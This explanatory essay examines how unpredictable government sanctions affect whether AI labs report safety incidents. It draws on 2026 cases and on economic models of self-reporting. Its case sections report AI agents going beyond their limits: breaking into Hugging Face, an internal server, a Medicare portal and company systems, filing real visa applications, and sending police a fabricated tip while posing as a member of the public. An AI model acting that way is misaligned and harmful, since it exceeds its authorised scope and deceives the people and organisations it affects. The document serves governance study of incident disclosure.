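# Unpredictable government punishment and AI labs' willingness to report safety incidents

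## What AI labs are asked to report, and what came to light in 2026

AI incident reporting means telling an authority, an injured party or the public that an AI system, or access to one, has caused harm or escaped its limits. The people with the most to report work at frontier developers, usually called labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) account for most of the cases that became public in 2026.

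Governments depend on the labs for information about incidents because the records of what a model did in training or testing sit on the labs' servers, where no inspector routinely reads them. A report is therefore usually a company's account of its own failure, and it gives the government much of what it would need to punish the company. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of a test, though California and the European Union have rules of their own. For now, then, governments depend heavily on labs' willingness to report. Whether labs would stay willing if punishment were erratic or politically motivated became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when a series of cases became public in under three months.

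### Breaches, misbehaviour and capabilities

Governments want AI labs to report access breaches, model misbehaviour and dangerous capabilities. These differ in who gets hurt and who else can see what happened, so a lab that doesn't report has a very different risk of being found out in each case.

An access breach happens when an outsider, or an insider without permission, gets into a lab's models, internal systems or model weights. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.) Suppose a contractor copies a lab's weights onto a private drive. The lab loses valuable property, and the copy may later endanger other people if it reaches someone who strips out its safeguards. But the original file is still in place and the lab's systems run as before, so no third party has any reason to look for a theft. The lab itself may not know about it. If it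 does know and says nothing, it can expect the theft to stay secret unless the thief sells the copy or boasts about it.

Model misbehaviour means that a model takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that its operator's limits forbid. The harm tends to fall on someone outside the lab who has their own records. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a security incident. Four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own AI agents, models that act on computers by themselves, which it had been testing. Hugging Face had noticed the incident first, but victims will not always do so, because they can see an event without recognising what it is. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Claude sent the police a made-up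 tip about an unsolved murder while posing as someone who might know about the case, so the tip looked like a message from a member of the public.

A single event can be both a "control incident" and a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that US federal guidance from October 2026 treats the AI system as the source of a control incident and a computer system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI.

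A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, whether or not it has done so. Until it does, there is no victim to complain and no log on anyone else's server. In spring 2026, Anthropic predicted grave consequences for cybersecurity if its Mythos model were left unrestricted, and a rumour spread in the US Congress that the prediction was marketing. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, reports the rumour without endorsing it and says that nobody can prove or refute such a claim beforehand, so everyone has to rely on the people best placed to know. Most of those people work for the lab. Outsiders would have the same difficulty checking a lab that understated a capability.

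Outside testers narrow the gap somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a later version, Mythos 5, and reported on 4 August that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, which affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this. The government did not need a report from the lab, because its own staff were running the test. But testers can only do this with a model that the lab gives them. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used. If that prototype had had a dangerous ability but not acted on it, hardly anyone outside the company could have found out.

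### Who hears about it

"Disclosure" can mean telling the affected party, telling a government or telling the public. A lab can do any one of these without the others.

The affected party needs practical detail quickly. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, it contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. A government needs enough detail to warn other possible victims and compare cases across companies, and it is also the audience that can fine a lab, cut its contracts or restrict its products. The public includes customers, investors, newspapers and rival labs. After OpenAI went public on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating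 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. A confidential report from OpenAI to a regulator would not have prompted that review unless the regulator had passed the news on.

A lab can have reasons other than self-interest for withholding details from the public. In October Anthropic briefed the White House on a set of cases and notified every government agency involved, but it did not publicly name the organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives two reasons: the organisations had asked not to be named, and naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems.

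"The government" is also more than one recipient. In the Australian case below, the affected party was a government agency, so a single message might have notified both the agency and the government. OpenAI sent the message to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents tabled in parliament, which show that the news took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

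### The cases of 2026

The Hugging Face affair followed an access breach inside OpenAI by the company's own models. From 26 June, agents under test took administrator control of an internal server that supplied software to the company's research systems. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a full compromise, similar to what an outside attacker might have left.

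In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to look up government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and the model reached non-public parts of the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI maintains that the model saw no individual records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects doubts about what happened. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is quoted there as thinking it "still unclear" whether the event was a hack. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has released the agent's logs.

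Google's case happened during an exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The exercise featured a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. Gemini entered the systems of three real companies, and Google says it stopped once it was clear they were real. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified the labs concerned in late July.

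Anthropic's later cases were milder. One model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. This produced 20 incomplete applications across May and August. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. An intrusion from January was more serious. It was the fourth of its kind at Anthropic, and the company's July search had missed it. Anthropic disclosed it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

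Two other accounts establish dates in the table. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare case at the United Nations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) breaks down the visa applications by month.

| What happened | Lab found it | Lab told those affected, and governments | Public learned | First to reveal it | Account |
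|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took control of an internal OpenAI server, 26 June–4 July | First alert 27 June; compromise recognised 5 July | Maker of the server software, 6 July | By 26 August | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; EU AI Office, date unclear | 16 July (the break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face | OpenAI; Fischer and Presta |
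| OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June local time | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 23 September | Prime Minister Albanese | Information Age; Xinhua |
| Gemini entered three companies' systems, May | Late July at the latest | The three companies, date unclear | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* | Sabin |
| Claude entered a fourth organisation's systems, January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic | Anthropic |
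| Claude filed 20 US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Date unclear | White House and State Department, by 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic | Hoefer; EconoTimes |
| Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, 18 July | Late September | Police, early October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police, on the same day | Hoefer; Fortune |

### Where the time went

A long gap between an event and a report can result from concealment, slow detection or a long internal inquiry, though to outsiders it looks like concealment. The 2026 cases include all three causes.

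The Medicare case has the cleanest breakdown, thanks to the almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government had to table. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, in the course of a review that covered billions of training and test runs. The email to Services Australia followed 29 days after that. The total is 83 days, and OpenAI knew for roughly the last third of them. (Press reports say 84 because they count from 18 June, the date in the United States.)

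OpenAI says it waited 29 days because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its inquiry was complete, though it concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for both the access and its response. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman did not mention the matter, which casts some doubt on OpenAI's explanation. The public record does not show whether Altman kept quiet on purpose or did not know. The government was responsible for the delay after 10 September. Nearly two weeks passed between OpenAI's email and Albanese's speech, and the tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

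In the case of the police tip, Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice what its model had done and then perhaps one or two more to tell the police. The department's complaint of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting was fair, but a reporting deadline that started when Anthropic discovered the tip would have covered only the last week or two. The January intrusion took around seven months to detect. Anthropic's July search used a quick automated method, partly so that the company could disclose fast, and it missed a set of transcripts. After finding the fourth case in August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. How soon a lab finds an incident therefore depends partly on how much it spends on searching, and a lab that searches more thoroughly will have more incidents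 to report.

Slow detection does harm beyond annoying the victim. The first stray visa application dates from May and the other nineteen from August, so discovering the first one promptly could have prevented the rest.

Google's silence towards the public is harder to explain by the time needed to detect or investigate the intrusions. Even if Google knew nothing before Irregular's notice in late July, it took seven or eight weeks to confirm the intrusions, on 18 September, and did so only after the *Journal* had approached it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), Google's reason was that it saw a case of "mistaken identity" and not of misalignment, the term for a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. This explanation has some merit, since the model did stop. But the model had still entered three companies' systems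 without permission, and Google had the most to lose if the event counted as misalignment. Google did contact the companies, on a date it has not made widely known. OpenAI made a similar judgement in Australia. It told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' activity only on 24 September, two weeks after the Medicare email, on the ground that the activity fell below its disclosure thresholds.

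OpenAI called Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion began and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. This was prompt, but it is weaker evidence of candour than the timing suggests, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI would have gained very little by staying silent, and might have looked far worse a week later.

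The nine-day figure also depends on what counts as a lab "knowing". Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the test in question, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. The company took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. By 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls these missed warnings, and OpenAI grants that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. The earliest might have counted as near misses, events that did not become incidents but could foreseeably have done so. OpenAI took eight weeks if the count starts when an engineer first saw something odd, but less than a day if it starts when the company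 linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

These delays all come from incidents that became public, which are not a representative sample. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent cases through independent researchers, the AI companies, the firms that rogue agents had breached, and government testers. Most of these routes depend on a victim or tester being able to notice the incident. The table includes no theft of weights by an outsider and no hidden capability, but this could mean either that there were none in 2026 or that there were several and the labs did not disclose them.

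Punishment can directly affect only how long a lab takes to report an incident once it knows about it. That took 29 days in the Medicare case, seven or eight weeks at Google, and a week or two before Anthropic called the Philadelphia police. Punishment can also affect, less directly, how hard a lab looks for incidents. Would harsher, milder or more predictable punishment have changed when these incidents were reported?

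## Working out what a company gains and loses by reporting

Suppose a lab's security team has found an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed. The lab can tell the government or keep quiet, and either choice may lead to a sanction, meaning any harm the government imposes on the lab, such as a fine, a lost contract, a restriction on a product, or public blame. To keep the decision simple, assume for now that the lab knows how large the sanction would be in each case, though real labs often don't.

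### The reporting sum

A lab that reports pays the sanction for a reported incident. It also bears other costs: victims may sue, customers may leave, and rivals may learn from the report how its systems work. A lab that keeps quiet pays nothing unless the incident comes to light anyway, and then it pays the sanction for a concealed incident, which is normally larger. If the lab cares only about its average costs, it reports when

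r + k < p × S

Here r is the sanction after a report, k is the other losses from reporting, p is the detection probability (the chance that an unreported incident comes to light), and S is the sanction for a concealed incident.

Suppose the probability of detection (p) is 0.3. In millions of dollars, the sanction for a concealed incident (S) is 100, the sanction after a report (r) is 20, and lawsuits and other costs of reporting (k) come to 5. Reporting costs 25 and silence costs 30 on average, so the lab reports. But the margin is small. The lab would stay silent if it put the probability of detection below 0.25, if the sanction after a report rose above 25, or if lawsuits and other costs came to more than 10.

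Counting all the lawsuits and lost customers that follow a report would overstate k, because a concealed incident can lead to them too. Only the extra cost of reporting belongs in k. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost a company 8 after a report and 10 after a discovery, and the chance of discovery is 0.3, then the expected cost of staying silent is 3 (0.3 × 10) and k is 5 (8 − 3).

The probability of detection, p, likely varies more between incidents than the other numbers do. In the Hugging Face case, the victim already had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. If p was 0.9, the expected loss from silence was 90, and OpenAI would have done better to report under almost any sanction. When a contractor copies a lab's weights onto a private drive, p might be 0.05. The expected loss from silence is then 5, no more than the loss from the lawsuits and departing customers that a report would bring,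 so the lab gains nothing by reporting even if the government promises no sanction. Much the same is true of a dangerous capability that nobody has used. These figures are invented, but it is hard to dispute that p is higher in the Hugging Face case than in the other two.

### Why reporters can pay less

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a lower sanction for reporters need not encourage carelessness. In their model, people decide whether to do something harmful that benefits them, knowing that an authority will inspect some of the population and fine the offenders it finds. A person goes ahead if the benefit exceeds the expected fine, which is the chance of inspection times the fine, or 30 with the numbers above. Suppose the authority now offers a guaranteed charge of 30, or slightly less, to anyone who confesses. This charge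 is about the same as the expected fine, so someone who would gain 40 from the act still goes ahead and someone who would gain 20 still holds back, but the people who go ahead now confess.

Companies don't choose to have incidents, but Kaplow and Shavell note that their argument also covers harm that happens only with some probability, as when a firm takes too few precautions and later has a spill to report. If reporting an incident and hiding it would each cost a lab 30, and skipping a containment check adds a one-in-ten chance of an incident, then skipping the check has an expected cost of 3, whether the lab would report the incident or hide it.

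In the base case, reporting costs 25 in total, 5 less than silence. This weakens deterrence slightly, because someone who stood to gain 27 from a harmful act would now go ahead. Giving companies a clear reason to report means losing some deterrence, and the size of the leniency determines how much.

In return, the authority saves effort. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have had an incident, and the authority inspects three in ten companies. Without self-reporting, it carries out 300 inspections and finds about 60 of the incidents. If all 200 companies come forward, it needs to inspect only three in ten of the other 800, which takes 240 inspections, and it knows about all 200 incidents. The authority saves even more when it knows that something happened but not who did it, because one confession ends the search. Hugging Face was partway through such a search when OpenAI called.

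Reports also cost money to process. Suppose an inspection costs 10 and handling a payment costs 5. Each report saves an expected 3 in inspections but adds 3.5 in payment handling, because the authority now handles a payment every time instead of three times in ten. For trivial incidents, self-reporting can therefore cost more than it saves. This matters for AI because labs carry out millions of test runs, and a rule requiring them to report every oddity would overwhelm whoever had to read the reports.

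Reporting also benefits a company by removing risk. A company that stays silent has a 70% chance of paying nothing and a 30% chance of paying 100. If it dislikes risk, perhaps because paying 100 would bankrupt it, it might pay 35 to avoid that gamble. The government could then charge it anything up to 35 for reporting and still get the report. Deterrence would be no weaker, because the company already considered the threat of punishment as bad as a certain loss of 35.

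Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added early repair to these advantages. A company that hides a violation repairs the damage only if the authority catches it, whereas a company that reports has no secret to protect and can start at once. Suppose a repair costs 4 and prevents 20 of further harm. With a 0.3 chance of detection, the expected gain is 0.3 × 16, or 4.8, if companies repair only after being caught, and 16 if they report and repair. A lab can make some repairs secretly, such as taking a compromised server offline, but it can't replace a victim's stolen passwords without telling the victim. Most of the gain from repair goes to the victim. It counts in the lab's own calculation only if the law makes the lab pay more for greater harm.

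Many offenders stay silent despite this favourable arithmetic. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the reduction for confessing is often too small, that people may underestimate the sanction or not realise what they have done, and that some know their own case is unlikely to be discovered. The last explanation is the most troubling for AI incidents, because a government has to set its sanctions for the average case while each lab knows the details of its own. If the average detection probability is 0.3 but a lab puts its own at 0.1, that lab expects a sanction of 10 if it stays silent and still faces 25 if it reports. Reports will therefore tend to come from labs whose incidents someone else would probably have noticed.

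### What outsiders can infer from silence

Governments would have little need to reward companies for reporting incidents if they could treat silence as an admission that one had occurred. Outsiders can sometimes do this, through a process economists call unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent students average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing theirs. The average among those still silent falls to 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 reveals their grade too, and so on until staying silent is as bad as having the lowest grade.

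*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gave the classic explanation for why this can fail, that some people stay silent because they have no information and can't prove it. Suppose half the students haven't received their grades yet. By Smith's equations, the students who do know their grades now stay silent if they are below about 2.83, which is roughly two in five of them. Outsiders estimate a silent student's grade at 2.83 because the students who don't know their grades pull up the average. Concealing bad news is less safe when fewer people are uninformed. If only one student in ten is waiting for grades, the cut-off falls to about 2.48 and roughly a quarter of the informed students stay silent.

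AI labs often don't know about their own incidents, and in 2026 they overlooked some for weeks or months. A lab that reports nothing may have had no incident, missed one, or hidden one. As long as labs keep overlooking incidents, outsiders can't tell a lab that is hiding one from a lab that missed one.

A government can find out more than a customer can. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. But officials need some reason to suspect a particular lab before they use those powers, and a lab that doesn't report an incident doesn't give them one.

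Heavier penalties for concealment can reduce disclosure, even though a larger S favours reporting in the reporting sum. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who may hide bad news about an asset and must pay the buyer damages if the truth comes out. Over a wide range of assumptions, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing, which makes silence more profitable. This result depends on the money going to the buyers, so it applies much more to lawsuits by investors and customers than to fines.

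### The incentive not to look

A lab can only report what it knows, and it decides how hard to look for problems. Looking can be expensive, and disclosing what it finds can lead to fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the example of the Coors Brewing Company, which commissioned a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado. Coors learned that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol and disclosed it. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although its regulator would never have known about the emissions without the review.

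In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that companies have less reason to audit themselves than society would like, because an audit makes violations more likely to be detected. It leaves a paper trail and employees who have read it. Suppose a violation does 100 of harm and is detected 30% of the time after an audit but only 15% of the time otherwise. To make a company that has audited itself face an expected fine of 100, the regulator must set the fine at about 333. A company that never audits then expects to pay only 50. If the repair costs 40, finding and fixing the problem is worth 60 to society but only 10 to the company. If the repair costs 120, more than the harm, it makes sense for the company to leave the problem alone, but the audit has still doubled its expected fine.

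Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion without any fines. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If the law makes it publish the result, bad news reduces its sales. If publication is voluntary, it publishes good news and withholds bad news. Firms with bad news can then "ride on the coattails" of firms that never tested. Firms therefore test more when publication is voluntary, so a duty to report can reduce the amount there is to report. This is a weak argument for making incident reports voluntary, because incident reports consist of bad news, and firms would keep the additional bad news to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society, and that a government that could perfectly control how much firms test should make them disclose the results.

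*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) applied this reasoning to companies that police their own staff. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates it with a firm that is liable for all its employees' wrongdoing. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects each offence with probability one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the firm's expected fines rise whether or not it monitors. Arlen and Kraakman have in mind securities firms that tape their brokers' phone calls. The government's evidence of alleged wrongdoing at the firm Princeton Newport came partly from the firm's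 own tapes.

Agent logs, the records of what a lab's AI agents did, are a close equivalent of those tapes. But a broker who knows about the tapes may behave better for fear of being fired, and an AI model has no job to lose. Closer review of the logs therefore reduces incidents mainly when engineers use what they find to retrain the model or tighten its limits.

Suppose a lab's agents cause ten incidents a year. A light review of the logs finds two of them and a close review finds eight. The lab reports every incident it finds, at the base-case cost of 25 each. An incident it doesn't find has a one-in-ten chance of coming out, since the lab has no internal report on it and no employee knows enough to leak it. With a sanction of 100, each undetected incident costs the lab an expected 10.

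| | Light review | Close review, same number of incidents | Close review, half as many incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Found and reported, at 25 each | 2 (cost 50) | 8 (cost 200) | 4 (cost 100) |
| Not found, at an expected 10 each | 8 (cost 80) | 2 (cost 20) | 1 (cost 10) |
| Total before paying reviewers | 130 | 220 | 110 |

If closer review only uncovers incidents, it costs the lab 90 more, not counting the reviewers' pay. If engineers use the findings to halve the number of incidents, it saves the lab 20, and is worth doing as long as the extra review costs less than that. All three columns assume the lab reports every incident it knows about, but with a light review it would still tell the government about only two incidents in ten, because it doesn't find the rest.

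One solution is to impose the same penalty for any incident that outsiders discover, whether or not the lab knew about it. If the penalty is 250, an incident that the lab misses carries an expected loss of 25, the same as one it reports. The lab's total expected loss is then 250 under either kind of review, or 125 if close review halves the number of incidents. Arlen and Kraakman get a similar effect by sparing companies that monitor properly, but a court then has to know what proper monitoring is. The right standard for agent logs is not obvious, since even Anthropic's large July search missed an intrusion.

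Regulators may not be able to see how hard a company looked for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging this by how the violation came to light. Suppose that regulators find a revealing internal document at 70% of the companies that audited themselves and were caught, and at 20% of those that were caught without having done an audit. A regulator can then set a low fine when it finds such a document and a high one when it doesn't. With the detection probabilities above, fines of one and a third times the harm and eight times the harm give both kinds of company an expected fine equal to the harm. (The paper prints the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the arithmetic requires one and a third.) This reverses the usual instinct to treat an internal memo about the problem as an aggravating fact.

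Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 suggests that other motives can outweigh a lab's incentive not to look for incidents. The company widened its search after finding a fourth intrusion, when it could have stopped. Labs have commercial reasons to know how their models misbehave, and a lab that has promised the public a thorough search has its reputation at stake. But heavier sanctions don't strengthen those motives, so a lab that searches willingly under light sanctions might search less under heavy ones.

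### Engineers, lawyers and executives

Reporting decisions involve several people, although the analysis so far treats a lab as one person weighing gains and losses. An engineer sees an odd log entry, a manager decides whether to pass it on, lawyers advise on what to disclose, and executives choose. None of them bears all of the company's losses. An engineer who raises the alarm may delay a launch and bring blame on colleagues, while the company would be the one punished for staying silent. A lawyer may worry more about an admission being used in court than about the trust the company would lose by disclosing late. An executive may have left the company before anything becomes public.

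These differences can reverse the decision. Suppose an executive would lose 10 in personal standing if the company reported an incident, and 20 if it stayed silent and the incident was discovered. With a detection probability of 0.3, the executive's expected loss from silence is 6, so the executive prefers silence even though the company would be better off by 5 if it reported.

Arlen and Kraakman accept that managers bear much of the cost of policing and don't directly bear the company's liability. But they reply that managers still put considerable weight on profits, and that divided interests make every form of corporate liability less effective without changing which form is best. They propose adding incentives for individuals, such as personal liability for supervisors or rewards for employees who report wrongdoing. This is a reasonable defence of using the model to compare rules, but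 it gives less support for using the model to predict what a particular lab will do. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a whole firm might discourage monitoring within professional firms, a category that included the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. A company's internal structure may therefore affect which penalties work, not only how well they work.

Divided interests can also make concealment harder, because everyone who knows about an incident might talk. If each person has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the probability of detection is about 10% with five people and about 26% with fifteen, just above the point at which the base-case lab would rather report. Executives who wanted to keep the option of staying silent would therefore have a reason to involve as few people as possible in the investigation, which would make it harder to find out what went wrong.

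## What unpredictable punishment does to that decision

In practice, a lab has to guess how officials will react to an incident. If it can't predict their reaction, it may not report the incident. Whether it stays silent depends on why punishment is unpredictable and whether the uncertainty affects companies that report incidents, companies that hide them, or both.

### Four kinds of punishment

People who complain of erratic punishment may mean sanctions that are harsh, have known odds, have unknown odds, or depend on who the company is. The example here is the $20 million sanction that a lab pays after a report.

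A government that raises the sanction to 200 for every lab that reports is harsh but predictable. Reporting now costs the lab 205 and silence costs 30, so it hides the incident because of the sanction's size, with uncertainty playing no part.

A government could instead impose no penalty on 98 of every 100 labs that report an incident, and a penalty of 1,000 on the other two. The average penalty is still 20. A lab can't know in advance which group it will be in, but it can calculate its chances.

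With unknown odds, officials might impose 1,000, and there is no rule or track record from which to estimate how often they would. Economists call this ambiguity, and people treat it differently from a known risk. *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) recounts Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 30 yellow balls and 60 that are blue or red in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer a bet on yellow to a bet on blue, as if there were fewer than 30 blue balls. They also tend to prefer a bet on "blue or red" to one on "yellow or red", as if there were more than 30. No single guess about the number of blue balls justifies both choices, but in each case people choose the bet whose odds they know.

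Finally, the same incident might bring one lab a penalty of 20 and its rival a penalty of 1,000 because the rival had criticised a minister. The rival may be able to predict its penalty accurately, but nobody could work it out from the published rules or from anything the rival did in the incident.

The claim that erratic punishment makes companies hide rests on three premises:

- Companies dislike uncertainty about a sanction, and not only its average size.
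- A company that reports takes on more of that uncertainty than a company that stays silent.
- Openness has no other benefit large enough to make up for the extra risk.

### Whether companies dislike uncertainty

A lab that cares only about the average sanction has no preference between a guaranteed sanction of 20 and a 2% chance of 1,000. Shareholders who own pieces of many companies might want executives to think this way, since a disaster at one company does them little damage. But each executive has only one career, which a sanction of 1,000 could end.

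The size of the company also matters, because a lab can't pay more than it is worth. For a small lab worth 200, a 2% chance of the extreme sanction of 1,000 costs only 4 on average. If the lab cares only about averages, it would rather report under the erratic rule than under a fixed penalty of 20.

*Harmful, harmless, and beneficial uncertainty in law*, by Baker (a different Baker) and Raskolnikov, finds that legal uncertainty hurts even a company of this kind when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement, or when they bring larger sanctions. Suppose the law requires a lab to spend 20 on reviewing its logs and charges 5 for every 1 it falls short. A lab that spends 20 pays no sanction. If the requirement is equally likely to turn out to be 10 or 30, the same lab overspends by 10 half the time, with no refund, and falls 10 short the other half, when it pays 50. Its average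 sanction is 25. Baker and Raskolnikov think this explains why large corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. A report gives officials the details they need to measure a shortfall, so labs that report are more exposed to this uncertainty.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that individuals dislike uncertain fines. Baker and colleagues gave 44 students 40 shekels each (about $8). In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep the money or take 30 shekels more and risk "being caught and required to pay a fine". Two randomly chosen rounds determined what each student was paid. Taking the extra money was always the better choice on average. In some rounds, the students knew both the fine and the chance of paying it, such as a 10% chance of a 60-shekel fine. In others, a coin toss would decide whether the fine was 50 or 70 shekels, or whether the chance of paying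 it was 5% or 15%. In the most uncertain rounds, the students knew the possible values but not how likely each was.

The students took the extra money 75 times out of 132 when they knew both the fine and the chance of detection. They took it 44 times when coin tosses would determine both, and 31 times when they knew only the possible values.

This reaction is much stronger than ordinary caution would justify. Tossing a coin between fines of 50 and 70 is hardly riskier than a fine of 60, and a detection chance that is equally likely to be 5% or 15% amounts to a 10% chance. Yet the coin toss over the fine alone cut the count from 75 to 53, and the coin toss over detection cut it from 75 to 60. The students may have disliked working through a gamble within a gamble. A lab with lawyers and accountants can do that arithmetic, so it would probably react less to known odds, but its lawyers are less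 help when nobody knows the odds.

*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) cites a driving experiment with a similar result. Participants earned $1.00 minus any fine for speeding and $0.60 for keeping to the limit. One enforcement regime caught a third of speeders and fined them 90 cents, while the other caught two thirds and fined them 45 cents, so both cost a speeder 30 cents on average. Participants sped about 60% of the time when they knew only that the regimes were equally likely, and significantly more often when they knew which one applied.

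### Where the uncertainty falls

Uncertainty discouraged wrongdoing in both experiments, but this doesn't show that erratic punishment would encourage labs to report incidents, because the experiments measured only whether people commit an offence. The students could avoid every uncertain fine by leaving the 30 shekels alone. A lab that has already found an incident may face a sanction whether it reports or not, so a dislike of uncertainty pushes it towards whichever choice is less uncertain, which could be staying quiet.

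The lab is also choosing between losses. Baker and colleagues note that people choosing between a certain loss and a 25% chance of losing four times as much tend to gamble. People become cautious again when there is a small chance of a very large loss. Executives with these tendencies would be drawn to silence, which risks a loss of 100, and deterred from reporting if it carried a 2% chance of losing 1,000.

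Suppose a risk-averse lab scores each choice by adding its average loss to 0.005 times the variance, a measure of how widely the possible losses are spread, and picks the choice with the lower score. If the lab stays silent, it has a 30% chance of losing 100. The average loss is 30 and the variance is 2,100 (0.3 × 0.7 × 100²), so silence scores 30 + 10.5, or 40.5. Reporting brings a certain loss of 25, so it scores 25. The lab therefore reports, and it prefers reporting by a wider margin than a lab that considers only average losses.

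If a 2% chance of a punishment of 1,000 replaces the certain punishment of 20, the average stays the same, but the variance rises to 19,600, which adds 98 to the cost of reporting. The total is now 20 + 5 + 98 = 123, so the lab hides the incident. It would hide it even if it were sure the incident would come out, because waiting to be caught would cost only 100.

The government might try to be even-handed by applying the same lottery to labs that hide incidents. A lab caught hiding one would face a penalty of 80 plus a 2% chance of another 1,000, which still averages 100. Silence now costs 69.9, far less than the 123 for reporting, so the lab still hides the incident. A lab that reports always enters the lottery, while one that stays silent enters it only if the incident comes to light, so the chance of the extreme sanction is 2% after a report and 0.6% after silence.

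If the detection probability rises to 0.8, silence costs 166.4 and the lab reports.

| Who faces the 2% chance of 1,000 | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence, detection 0.3 | Cost of silence, detection 0.8 | Lab reports if detection is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 | 40.5 | 88 | 0.18 |
| Reporters only | 123 | 40.5 | 88 | Never reports |
| Reporters, and concealers who get caught | 123 | 69.9 | 166.4 | 0.56 |
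| Only concealers who get caught | 25 | 69.9 | 166.4 | 0.10 |

Every row has the same average sanctions, 20 after a report and 100 after a discovery. Unpredictability discourages reporting when it falls more heavily on labs that report than on labs that conceal, and encourages it when the reverse is true. A government that is equally erratic towards everyone will usually produce the situation in the third row. The harder an incident is to detect, the more of the uncertainty falls on labs that report.

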